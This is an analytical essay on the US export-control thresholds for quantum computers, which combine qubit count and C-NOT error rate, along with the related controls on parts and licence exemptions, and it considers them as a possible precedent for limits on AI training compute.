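# Export controls on quantum computers as a precedent for limits on AI training compute

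## What a performance threshold in export control is

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to another country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Many of its controls rest on a performance threshold, a measurable figure, such as a speed or an accuracy, above which a product or activity falls under the law. The BIS rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), issued in September of that year, set a threshold for quantum computers that combines a machine's number of quantum bits with its error rate.

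Numerical limits also exist for artificial intelligence (AI). Some apply to the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, and others to the total computation used to train a model. They are similar enough to the quantum rule to raise the question of whether its design could be used to limit the training of the most capable AI systems. No known official document proposes the quantum rule as a template for AI, so any answer is an analyst's argument, not government policy.

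US documents from late 2026 use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI. For example, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers".

### How a licence works

The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of the items whose export it licenses. It has ten categories, such as electronics or lasers and sensors, each divided into the same five groups, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which for quantum computers is 4A906. The 4 is the category for computers, and the A is the group for equipment and components, as opposed to software or materials. The 906 falls in the range for controls that several governments have adopted in parallel, without waiting for the field's formal international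 body to agree on them.

An entry describes the items it covers, often with a threshold, and gives the reasons for controlling them, such as national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. An exporter first finds the entry that fits the product, then checks the Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. If there is an X in the destination's row under a column that applies to the product, the exporter needs a licence, unless a licence exception applies.

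BIS illustrates this with an invented case, a $10,000 item being shipped to Chad. The item's entry lists national security and anti-terrorism as reasons for control. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. An exception in the entry covers shipments worth up to $5,000, so the exporter has to look for another exception or apply for a licence.

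Most of this lookup is unnecessary for quantum computers. Unless an exception applies, BIS requires a licence to export them to any destination, on grounds of national security and regional stability. Officials review applications differently depending on the destination. They start from a presumption of approval for Country Group A:1, which is mostly US allies, and from a presumption of denial for groups D:1 (countries that raise national-security concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). China is in both D:1 and D:5. For all other destinations, officials review applications case by case, weighing factors such as whether the export would add to the military potential of a D:1 or D:5 country.

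Export controls can apply even when nothing is shipped abroad. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", as BIS explained in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). For example, the controls can apply when a foreign engineer reads design files in a Maryland laboratory.

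### Why the rule gives a number

A performance threshold covers products that nobody has built yet. If BIS listed products by name instead, it would have to amend the list for every new model, and a manufacturer could escape the control by selling the same machine under another name.

A performance threshold also lets exporters determine for themselves whether an item is controlled. BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2010), which asked the public how to make the list clearer, described the ideal of a "positive" list. Such a list describes items by measurable qualities, such as accuracy, speed or wavelength, and avoids open-ended wording or guesses about what the designer intended. Someone with technical knowledge of an item but no knowledge of export law should ordinarily be able to classify it without asking the government. The system depends heavily on this because the exporter makes the first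 decision.

Sometimes the measurement already exists for commercial reasons. The 2024 rule also covers certain purified forms of silicon and germanium, which some quantum computers need. Sellers ship these materials with certificates of their isotopic make-up, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the certificates help inspectors tell whether a batch is above or below the threshold.

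Other governments use similar tests. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its published criteria for choosing dual-use items include whether states outside the group can supply the item, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can make "a clear and objective specification" of it (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018).

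The number in a performance threshold is clear, but it stands in for qualities that are harder to measure. When BIS proposed in 2010 to sort controlled items into tiers, its two main tests were how much military or intelligence advantage an item gives the United States and whether other countries can get it elsewhere. Neither appears on a data sheet, so officials have to find a figure that does and that rises and falls with the quality they care about. If the figure stops tracking that quality, the threshold is no longer useful, even though it is still clear.

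### Qubits, gates and errors

Two figures on a quantum computer's data sheet matter, and one is the number of physical qubits. A physical qubit is a two-level quantum system, such as an atom or a small superconducting circuit, that serves as the machine's basic unit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 17 billion at 34 qubits, the lowest count in the US rule. A measurement returns only one string of 34 zeros and ones, so the machine can't be treated as doing 17 billion calculations at once and printing every result. A quantum algorithm has to arrange the combination so that useful strings become likely.

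A quantum computer calculates with gates, which are basic operations on one or two qubits. The two-qubit gate in the US rule is the controlled-NOT, or C-NOT, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. If each gate fails with probability *e*, and failures are independent, a calculation of *G* gates runs without a fault with probability (1 − *e*)^*G*. At an error rate of one in a hundred, a calculation of a thousand gates runs without a fault about once in 23,000 attempts. At one in a thousand, it does so more than a third of the time.

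Code-breaking needs far more than a thousand gates. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the difficulty of factoring, which here means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the length of the key. For the methods then known for ordinary computers, the number grew much faster. But the quantum calculation is so long that, without error correction, gate errors would ruin it almost at once. Error correction combines many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit and repeatedly checks them for faults. It works only if the physical gates are already fairly accurate, and the less accurate they are, the more physical qubits each logical qubit needs. A code-breaking machine therefore needs both many qubits and good ones, so the number of qubits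 alone would be a poor guide to how close a machine is to breaking codes.

### Training runs: speed and total

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A training run is this process from start to finish. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of AI development that takes the most computation.

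Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications or additions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is six FLOP per weight per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, with two used to produce the output and four to work out and apply the correction. Training a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) weights on 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

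The total number of operations in a run is easy to confuse with the speed of the machine, which is measured in operations per second. A computer that sustains 10¹⁸ operations per second performs 10²⁶ operations in 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. A computer a hundred times as fast performs the same number in 10⁶ seconds, or less than twelve days, so the total alone does not indicate how fast the machine was.

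Even specialists' summaries can confuse a total number of operations with a rate. In the same month as the quantum rule, BIS proposed that AI developers report their largest training runs and that owners report their largest computing clusters. *Commerce Announces New Trade Controls Affecting Quantum Technologies and AI Developers* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a run and a "theoretical maximum" of 10²⁰ operations for a cluster. The second figure makes sense only as operations per second, because a cluster's total keeps growing for as long as it runs.

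### What a limit can apply to, and what happens at the line

A limit on a single machine is the simplest kind to apply. Under the quantum entry, an exporter counts a computer's qubits and measures its C-NOT error to determine whether it is controlled. The weakness is that a buyer may collect many machines that are each below the limit.

A limit on a stock of machines applies to their combined performance. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets such a limit for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will serve a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Combined performance is still a measure of speed, however, so a smaller stock can do the same total computation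 by running longer.

A limit on a training run applies to the total computation used, regardless of which machines perform it. This comes closest to what a regulator of AI training would want to limit, but an inspector cannot determine the total by examining a chip. That requires knowing what the chips did and for how long.

Whatever its target, a legal threshold can be a trigger, which starts duties such as reporting or licensing, or a cap, which may not be passed at all. Sastry and colleagues discuss both for AI: compulsory reports on training compute, and "compute caps" that would be enforced by physical limits on the connections between chips. The quantum threshold is a trigger. It requires exporters to apply for a licence but doesn't limit how large a quantum computer a company in the United States can build. For a buyer in a D:5 country, the presumption of denial makes the trigger close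 to a cap on imports, although the number in the rule is the same for everyone.

### An object and an activity

An exporter can test a quantum computer before it crosses a border, but a training run is an activity rather than an object. A company can carry it out in a domestic data centre, on chips it already owns, without exporting anything.

Some of the arguments for controlling AI chips are weaker when applied to training runs. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies make the chips. A run is quantifiable, and a large one is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Excludability applies less well, because it depends on a seller being able to refuse to transfer a chip, and a run is not transferred to anyone. The Wassenaar criteria also fit runs only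 partly. A total in FLOP is a clear and objective specification, but the test of whether governments can control the export cannot be applied if nothing is exported.

US law already treats more than shipped goods as exports. Deemed exports cover knowledge transferred within the country, and the November 2026 rule covers customers who use chips remotely. In January 2025 BIS also created an entry for the weights of certain trained models, ECCN 4E091, which it removed in the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. All of these controls involve a foreign recipient, but a company that trains a model in the US for its own use has none. Would any part of a rule about quantum computers carry over to that company, whether the numerical threshold, the measurement in advance, the licence, or only the general idea of drawing a line?

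## How the US quantum rule sets its line by qubit count and error rate

The quantum rule sets its threshold in a table with eight steps. A quantum computer falls under ECCN 4A906.a if it has at least 34 physical qubits and its C-NOT error is at or below the table's limit for that number of qubits.

| Paragraph | Physical qubits | Falls under the entry if C-NOT error is at or below |
|---|---|---|
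| a.1 | 34–99 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) |
| a.2 | 100–199 | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| a.3 | 200–349 | 2 × 10⁻³ (1 in 500) |
| a.4 | 350–499 | 3 × 10⁻³ (1 in 333) |
| a.5 | 500–699 | 4 × 10⁻³ (1 in 250) |
| a.6 | 700–1,099 | 5 × 10⁻³ (1 in 200) |
| a.7 | 1,100–1,999 | 6 × 10⁻³ (1 in 167) |
| a.8 | 2,000 or more | any error |

The entry covers all machines with 2,000 or more qubits, whatever their error rate, and none with 33 or fewer. Between those sizes, a machine needs a licence if its error rate is low enough, and the cutoff rises with the number of qubits. The entry applies to machines that calculate with gates and to "measurement-based" ones, which calculate by measuring qubits that were linked beforehand. It excludes quantum annealers, which look for good solutions to a problem by letting qubits settle into a low-energy state.

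The table has not changed since 2024. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of the regulations, showed the same figures and definitions in *The Commerce Control List* on 12 August 2026. BIS published a correction in December 2024 under the original rule's title, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies*, but it fixed cross-references and two unrelated entries. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also amends the part of the regulations that contains the control list, but its stated aims concern AI chips and data centres.

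### Which qubits count

The rule counts only physical qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". The Bureau of Industry and Security defined each of these terms in technical notes to the entry.

A qubit is fully controlled if the operator can calibrate it, set its starting state, apply gates to it and read it out. It is working if it does universal quantum computation (the kind that can in principle run any quantum algorithm) at the accuracy given in the system's own specification. Qubits are connected if the machine can perform a two-qubit gate between any pair of working qubits, even a pair with no direct link. The C-NOT error is the average physical gate error of C-NOT gates between nearest-neighbour qubits.

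Of these definitions, "connected" is the broadest, because it includes qubits that can interact only through a chain of others. On many chips a qubit can interact only with its neighbours. To apply a gate to two distant qubits, the machine first moves the state of one towards the other by a series of swaps, each of which takes three C-NOTs. On a square grid of 100 qubits, opposite corners are 18 steps apart, so one gate between them takes 17 swaps and a final C-NOT, or 52 C-NOTs in all. If each C-NOT fails once in a thousand times, the whole operation fails about 5% of the time. A machine that can link any two qubits directly would fail 0.1% of the time on the same task. The rule treats the two machines the same because both have 100 connected qubits and a C-NOT error of 10⁻³.

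The manufacturer's own specification determines which qubits count as "working", so a stricter specification may free a machine from the licence requirement. Suppose a chip has 105 qubits, eight of them poor, and an average C-NOT error of 8 × 10⁻⁴. If a loose specification counts all 105 as working, the machine needs a licence. If a strict one counts only 97, the machine falls in the lowest range, where the error limit is 10⁻⁴, and it needs no licence unless excluding the poor qubits cuts the average error eightfold.

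Another note makes this a little harder to exploit by saying that a machine "supports" 34 qubits if it can confine, control, measure and process the information in that many. This suggests that BIS counts the qubits the hardware can use, regardless of how the owner has set it up, but no note covers qubits that the seller has switched off in software. Photonic machines, which compute with particles of light, show why BIS chose "supporting" over "containing". Their qubits exist only while a calculation runs, so an idle machine contains none.

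### BIS's reasons for using two figures

BIS explained in the Federal Register why the rule uses both qubit count and error rate. Qubit count measures engineering progress, because reaching hundreds or thousands of qubits takes advances in the processor, the control equipment and the readout, and in integrating them. Error rate measures qubit quality. BIS judged that the two together are a better measure of progress towards "quantum computers of concern" than either would be alone. A small machine with excellent gates may be easier to scale up than a large one with bad gates.

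The steps exist because of error correction. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a machine with more qubits can tolerate a higher physical error rate and still correct or mitigate its errors, until the tolerable rate levels off at about 10⁻² near 2,000 qubits.

That levelling-off matches a property of the surface code, the most studied method of error correction. The code spreads one logical qubit over a square patch of physical qubits. If the physical error rate is below a critical value of roughly 1%, a bigger patch makes the logical qubit more reliable. Above that value, adding qubits makes it less reliable, because they introduce faults faster than the checks can remove them.

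The table doesn't quite follow the explanation. If the tolerable error levels off at 10⁻², one would expect the last line to cover machines with 2,000 or more qubits only if their error is 10⁻² or less. That line has no error limit, so a 2,000-qubit machine whose gates fail one time in ten needs a licence even though the surface code could not correct its errors. Perhaps BIS thought, though it did not say so, that anyone able to build and control 2,000 connected qubits had already shown enough engineering skill.

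BIS was also vague about why the table starts at 34 qubits. It determined that "a near-term generation of quantum computers" would reach that count at the specified error rates, and that this was technologically advanced enough to warrant control. The threshold marks a stage of development before the machines become dangerous, and BIS named no harm that a 34-qubit machine could do, in code-breaking or anything else. BIS was more concrete about metal 3D printers in the same rule, where it justified controlling them by pointing to parts for aircraft, missiles and propulsion systems.

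*Export Controls as Innovation Marketing* (Nguyen, 2025), a law journal study of these controls, cites an estimate that breaking current encryption in eight hours would take 20 million physical qubits. That is ten thousand times the top step of the table and almost 600,000 times the bottom one, though later work has cut the estimate sharply. A regulator who wants to limit AI training has the same difficulty, since nobody knows the number of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous. The quantum rule at least shows that BIS was willing to set a line without such a number.

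### Testing the steps

Under the table, a machine with at least as many qubits as another and no higher an error rate is never controlled less strictly, so an exporter can't escape the control by improving the product. Any sensible two-part threshold should have this property.

Removing a single qubit can free a machine from the licence requirement. At a C-NOT error of 8 × 10⁻⁴, a machine with 100 qubits needs a licence and one with 99 does not, because the error limit rises tenfold at 100 qubits, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The limit doubles to 2 × 10⁻³ at 200 qubits, and each later step raises it by half or less, until the limit disappears.

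The simplest way to test whether all machines exactly on the line are equally advanced is to check whether the number of qubits multiplied by the permitted error stays constant. Half this product is the expected number of faults in a round where all the qubits pair off and each pair performs one C-NOT. For the smallest machine in each range, the product is 0.0034, 0.1, 0.4, 1.05, 2, 3.5 and 6.6, a rise of more than 1,900 times between 34 and 1,100 qubits. A 34-qubit machine on the line would average almost 600 such rounds per fault, while an 1,100-qubit machine on the line would average about three faults per round. The line therefore doesn't track the ability to run long calculations without error correction.

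A common rule of thumb puts the chance of a logical fault in the surface code at about 0.1 × (100*p*)^((*d*+1)/2) per round of checks, where *p* is the physical error rate and *d* is the code's "distance", the number of data qubits along one side of the patch. The exponent is the smallest number of physical faults that can combine to corrupt the logical qubit. A patch of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, including those that do the checking. The table below applies the formula to the smallest machine in each range, assuming the highest error rate at which it still needs a licence and the largest patch of odd distance that fits.

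| Qubits | C-NOT error | Qubits × error | Largest patch (distance; qubits) | Estimated logical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0034 | 3; 17 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 7; 97 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 200 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.4 | 9; 161 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 350 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1.05 | 13; 337 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 500 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 15; 449 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 700 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 | 17; 577 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,100 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 6.6 | 23; 1,057 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

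The logical error still rises by a factor of about twenty, but that is small compared with what an arbitrary table would give. With a flat limit of 10⁻³ at every size, for example, the last column would run from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹³. So the steps look as if someone worked out how accurate a machine of each size must be to hold one decent logical qubit, then rounded the answers. This is a reconstruction from the arithmetic. BIS has published no such calculation, the formula is rough, and other error-correcting codes would give other values. But it agrees with the reason BIS did give, and it would explain why BIS left the harm out of that reason, since a single logical qubit can't break any encryption.

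The table is weakest between 34 and 99 qubits, a range too wide for a single error limit. A 97-qubit machine with an error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ is just above the limit, so it needs no licence. If its qubits formed one error-correcting patch, its logical error would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ by the same estimate, some 150,000 times lower than that of the 1,100-qubit machine, which does need a licence. BIS wrote that its error limits would catch small systems with extremely good gates, but in this range they catch only those with an error of one in ten thousand or less. A further step at 50 or 60 qubits would have removed most of the problem, though it would have made the table longer.

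### Why not a single score?

The rule could instead have used "quantum volume", a single number that IBM researchers had already proposed for the overall ability of a machine. To measure it, a tester picks a number of qubits *n* and runs random circuits that are *n* layers deep, each layer applying random gates to random pairs of qubits. An ordinary computer works out which outputs a perfect machine would produce with above-median probability. The quantum computer passes at size *n* if it produces those outputs more than two-thirds of the time, with enough repetitions to rule out luck. Its quantum volume is 2ⁿ for the largest *n* that it passes.

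Quantum volume reflects much that the BIS table omits. Poor connections lower it, because gates between distant qubits need swaps, and so does interference between gates that run at the same time. But it would have drawn a very different line. A rough calculation, which assumes direct links between all qubits and no errors except those of the C-NOTs, gives the same score, about 2²⁵, to the 99-qubit machine that needs no licence and the 100-qubit machine that does. The 1,100-qubit machine with an error of 6 × 10⁻³ would score only about 2⁹, because gate errors would make it fail any larger test. Under a quantum-volume threshold, it would be the last of the three to need a licence.

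Quantum volume describes what a machine can do now without error correction, while the BIS table describes how far its makers have come towards machines that use it. The BIS table is therefore the better choice for a control aimed at future code-breaking. A regulator also could not use quantum volume to test the machines that matter most, because the test requires computing a perfect machine's outputs on an ordinary computer, which becomes impractical at around fifty qubits.

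The table also leaves out speed. A two-qubit gate takes tens of nanoseconds in a typical superconducting machine and often a thousand times as long in a trapped-ion machine. The rule treats the two machines the same if their qubit counts and error rates match, even though a calculation that takes a day on the first might take almost three years on the second. The limits on AI chips, by contrast, are built around speed.

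### Where the number 34 comes from

Nguyen lists eleven governments that adopted virtually identical limits between May 2023 and October 2024. Spain was first, followed by France, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Canada, Germany, Italy and Finland, and then by the United States in September 2024. BIS therefore published its explanation more than fifteen months after the figures first appeared.

Nobody else explained them. When the magazine New Scientist asked the British government for its reasons, officials replied that disclosing them would be a risk to national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. The same report quotes Christopher Monroe of the quantum-computer company IonQ: "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers." The French embassy was a little more forthcoming. In PC Gamer's *Multiple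 governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*, a spokesperson traces the limits to several years of negotiation under the Wassenaar Arrangement. (Both outlets describe the limit as "more than 34" qubits, but the US text includes machines with exactly 34.)

The embassy's answer explains why the figures match, but not why those figures were chosen. States in the Arrangement had evidently worked out a common text, and a number of them put it into national law when the group as a whole did not adopt it. DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), a notice by the German research network, drew a similar conclusion from the identical wording. It also objected that governments had given no valid justification and that the limits covered systems too weak for practical use. DFN guessed that officials feared what present hardware might lead to, and BIS more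 or less confirmed this about five weeks later.

An ordinary computer can still simulate a quantum computer at the rule's 34-qubit threshold. Describing 34 qubits takes 2³⁴ complex numbers, which at 16 bytes each take up about 275 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one large server. The threshold therefore doesn't mark the point where simulation becomes impossible, though a limit set there would make sense, because a machine that a laptop can simulate gives a foreign buyer nothing new.

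The server would also be fast enough. For each simulated gate, it has to read and rewrite the whole description, which takes about 1.1 seconds at 500 gigabytes a second. A real quantum computer with an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per two-qubit gate can expect its first error after about 10,000 such gates. The server could simulate that many in about three hours without error. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed, so the practical limit of this method is near 50 qubits, where the description takes 18 petabytes and only the largest supercomputers have close to enough memory.

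The rest of the table fits the simulation theory even less well. A 60-qubit machine with an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is far beyond exact simulation of this kind, yet it needs no licence.

It is hard to see why eleven governments would tie a security control to the memory of a mid-range server, though that could explain a line at 34 qubits. Simulating 34 qubits takes about 275 billion bytes, which is exactly 256 gigabytes as computer engineers count them, a common size for a server's memory. Because the operating system takes up some of that space, 33 qubits would fit and 34 would not. But storing the numbers at half the precision would move the line to 35.

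Another coincidence fits BIS's reasoning better. The smallest surface-code patch that can correct any single fault has 17 physical qubits, so a 34-qubit machine could just hold two such logical qubits, the minimum for a gate between logical qubits. That would make the first step a milestone of the kind BIS described. No official source mentions this either, though, and it is easy to find patterns in a number as small as 34.

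Nguyen doubts that the engineering matters much, arguing that governments set a limit of 2,000 qubits when the largest processor had 1,121 and no quantum computer was of practical use. Nguyen argues that lawmakers were moved by a shared vision of what quantum computers might one day do, and that the controls advertise national ambition and give the state some control over research exchanges. This may well describe the politics, but it is weaker as a criticism of the numbers, because a performance threshold is supposed to cover products that nobody has built yet, and 2,000 is only the highest of eight steps. The steps from 100 qubits upwards also follow error correction too closely to be merely symbolic. Nguyen's doubts are most persuasive about where the steps start, for which no government has given a technical reason that an outsider can check.

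### Measuring the error rate

Measuring how often gates fail is harder than counting qubits. The usual method is randomized benchmarking. A tester sets two qubits to 00, applies a sequence of *m* random operations from a set that an ordinary computer can easily simulate, and then applies a final operation calculated to undo them all. Without errors, the qubits would always return to 00. Errors make this less likely as the sequence grows, and over many sequences of different lengths the chance of returning follows a curve of the form *A* × *f*^*m* + *B*.

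The useful quantity is *f*, the rate of decay. Errors in setting up and reading out the qubits affect *A* and *B* but not *f*, so the method can measure gate errors separately. For two qubits, the average error of one random operation is ¾ × (1 − *f*).

That is still the error of a random operation, and the rule uses the error of the C-NOT. The tester therefore repeats the experiment with a C-NOT after every random operation and obtains a faster decay, *f*′. The C-NOT error is then ¾ × (1 − *f*′/*f*). If *f* is 0.9975 and *f*′ is 0.9965, the error is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, and a 100-qubit machine with that average needs a licence. If *f*′ were 0.9961, the error would be 1.05 × 10⁻³, and the machine would not need one. The two values of *f*′ differ by only 0.0004, and a tester needs a great many repetitions to measure *f*′ that precisely. The method also has a bias that repetition doesn't remove. When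 a gate errs in the same direction every time, the errors can add up or cancel, and the estimate may be several times too high or too low.

Whether a machine falls under the rule can also depend on how its error rates are averaged. A square grid of 100 qubits has 180 neighbouring pairs. If 170 of them have an error of 8 × 10⁻⁴ and the other ten are ten times worse, the mean is 1.2 × 10⁻³, which is above the limit, and the median is 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below it. The best pair might have an even lower error, and companies are most likely to quote that figure in a press release. BIS wrote "average", which most people would read as the mean. If that is what BIS meant, a seller who wants to avoid a licence has a reason to leave the ten bad connections in the product.

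Even with the mean settled, the following choices could each move a borderline machine across the line:

- Gates tested one pair at a time usually do better than gates running all over the chip at once, because neighbouring operations disturb each other.
- Physicists use two conventions for the error of a gate. For two qubits, one gives a figure 25% higher than the other, so 9 × 10⁻⁴ in the first becomes about 1.1 × 10⁻³ in the second.
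- Many machines have no C-NOT of their own. They build it from a different two-qubit gate and two or more single-qubit gates, whose errors may or may not go into the total.

A machine's measured error rate also depends on when it is tested. Stray fields and microscopic defects in the materials change the properties of qubits from hour to hour, and operators recalibrate them constantly, so a machine with an average error near 10⁻³ may be above the limit one day and below it a few days later. BIS did not specify a test method, the number of repetitions or the test conditions. It also did not say whether the figure that counts is the one on the day of shipment or the best the machine has ever reached. The word "supporting" suggests the best, but BIS applied it to the number of qubits and used the plainer word "having" for the error.

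The company exporting the machine makes all of these choices first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the notes to the entry should help the public work out how the controls apply, which leaves the measurement to the manufacturer. A cautious exporter can ask BIS for a formal classification, but BIS would base its decision on the exporter's own data. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat the test, and those who do would also need access to the machine.

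The licence requirement gives manufacturers a reason to overstate their error rates to BIS, but their own marketing offers some protection against this. Companies want to advertise low error rates, and one that tells customers its gates fail less than once in a thousand times will struggle to tell BIS that they fail more often. This check works only for companies that publish their results, and a laboratory that sells one machine to one buyer doesn't need to.

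## What else the quantum rule controls, whom it exempts and what it has done

A buyer who cannot import a controlled quantum computer might import the parts and build one. BIS therefore also listed many specialised parts and some materials, software and know-how. Most of the entries for parts and materials have their own thresholds, which do not depend on qubit counts or C-NOT error. Temperatures in the table are in kelvins (K) above absolute zero, so 4.5 K is about −269 °C.

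| Item | ECCN | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic chips | 3A901.a | Chips designed to work at 4.5 K or colder |
| Low-noise amplifiers | 3A901.b | Parametric amplifiers designed for use below 1 K, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels at any frequency from 2 to 15 GHz |
| Refrigerators | 3A904.a | At least 600 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 K or colder, for more than 48 hours |
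| Pulse-tube coolers | 3A904.b | Two-stage coolers that hold a temperature below 4 K and supply at least 1.5 watts of cooling at 4.2 K or colder |
| Wafer probers | 3B904 | Equipment that tests devices at 4.5 K or colder, on wafers at least 100 mm wide |
| Purified silicon and germanium | 3C907–3C909 | Less than 0.08% of the unwanted isotopes |
| Qubit chips | 4A906.b | Chips "specially designed" for a controlled quantum computer |
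| Control and measurement devices | 4A906.c | Devices "specially designed" for a controlled quantum computer |

### How the parts fit together

Superconducting qubits, the kind that Google and IBM use, work only at about 0.02 K. Every cable that carries control signals to them also lets in heat, which the refrigerator has to remove. The cooling power of these refrigerators falls roughly with the square of the temperature, so a model exactly at the 600-microwatt threshold can remove only about 24 microwatts at 0.02 K for all the qubits combined.

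The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the threshold on the refrigerators on the market. Laboratories doing basic research tend to buy the least powerful ones and developers of large quantum computers the most powerful, though BIS conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut". Some physicists who have no interest in computing will also need a licence.

Ordinary control chips stop working below about −40 °C, so engineers keep them away from the cold parts of a quantum computer and run cables to the qubits. BIS called the amount of cabling a significant barrier to larger machines. A cryogenic chip that works at around 4 K could sit inside the refrigerator and replace much of the cabling.

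The amplifiers strengthen the very faint signals that come back when the machine reads its qubits. By the usual convention, a noise figure of 0.015 decibels means about 1 K of added noise, and good transistor amplifiers add more than that.

The purified materials are for a different design, which stores each qubit in the spin of a particle inside silicon or germanium. About 4.7% of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nuclei act as tiny magnets and disturb the qubits. The US limit of 0.08% is almost sixty times lower. Wafer probers let developers of chip-based qubits test many devices at low temperatures before cutting up the wafer and mounting the chips, which makes each round of design faster.

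### What the controls on parts add

The table of qubits and errors applies to finished machines for export. A computer that a Chinese laboratory builds for itself never crosses a border, so US law can affect it only through the parts and knowledge that do. A limit on AI training would depend on chips for the same reason.

Parts are also easier to measure than whole computers. Measuring C-NOT error requires a working quantum computer and many choices about method, whereas a refrigerator's cooling power is normally listed on its data sheet. The entry covers systems "rated" to provide 600 microwatts, which leaves the rating to the manufacturer, but a customer who pays for 700 microwatts will probably want that figure in the contract.

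The entries for qubit chips and control devices are less independent, because they apply only to parts "specially designed" for a computer that the table already covers. If the computer's error rate is in doubt, it is also unclear whether its parts are controlled. BIS's general definition of "specially designed" usually excludes a part that manufacturers already use in an uncontrolled product. A standard box of control electronics that works equally well with a 20-qubit machine may therefore need no licence.

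The controls on parts also favour some designs over others. The qubit table treats all gate-based machines alike, but the refrigerators, amplifiers and cryogenic chips matter most to superconducting machines. Computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms depend heavily on lasers, and the 2024 rule added no entry for lasers, although BIS did name surface ion traps among the controlled qubit devices. A country that cannot buy the refrigerators could still invest in neutral-atom computers instead.

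Software and know-how have separate entries, 4D906 and 4E906. They cover the development and production of qubit chips and control devices, but the 2024 text doesn't mention know-how for the complete computer. This omission may matter little in practice, since most of the difficult knowledge concerns the parts. The European Union later made the same choice, according to the Spanish machine-tool association AFM, whose summary lists new software and technology controls only for the two groups of parts.

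### Annealers and remote users

Annealers are exempt whatever their size. The company D-Wave has sold annealers with more than 5,000 qubits, well above the 2,000 at which the table no longer sets an error threshold. Even without the exemption, the rule probably wouldn't have covered them, because a "working" qubit has to perform universal quantum computing and an annealer's qubits don't. The exclusion makes sense for a rule about code-breaking, since nobody knows how to run Shor's factoring algorithm usefully on an annealer. The refrigerator entry has no such exclusion, so a foreign company that wants to build its own annealer can still need a US licence for the cooling system.

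The quantum entries also don't control remote use. Most customers use quantum computers over the internet, and BIS has long held that renting computing time is not an export. The November 2026 rule on remote access changes that for some AI chips, but its stated aims don't extend to quantum computers, so a foreign customer can apparently still run programs on a controlled quantum computer in the United States without a licence, subject to the usual sanctions and bans on particular customers.

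BIS did not explain this gap in the 2024 rule. One possible reason is that a remote user gets answers but doesn't learn how to build the machine, and the answers from present machines have little military value. This reason would no longer hold once a quantum computer could break encryption, because a foreign intelligence service would then want only the answers. The operator could inspect customers' programs for signs of code-breaking, though the quantum entries don't require it.

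### The exemption for countries with matching controls

License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) lets US companies export an item without applying for a licence if the destination country has adopted equivalent controls on that item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists which countries qualify for which items, and from what date.

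For quantum computers, the list began on 6 September 2024 with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September, Norway in November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December, bringing the total to fourteen partners.

Fewer countries had matched the controls on parts. In December 2024, thirteen countries qualified for the licence exemption on cryogenic chips, eight for amplifiers, six for refrigerators and five for purified silicon and germanium. A US company could send a controlled quantum computer to France without a licence, but it needed one to send a refrigerator above the threshold separately.

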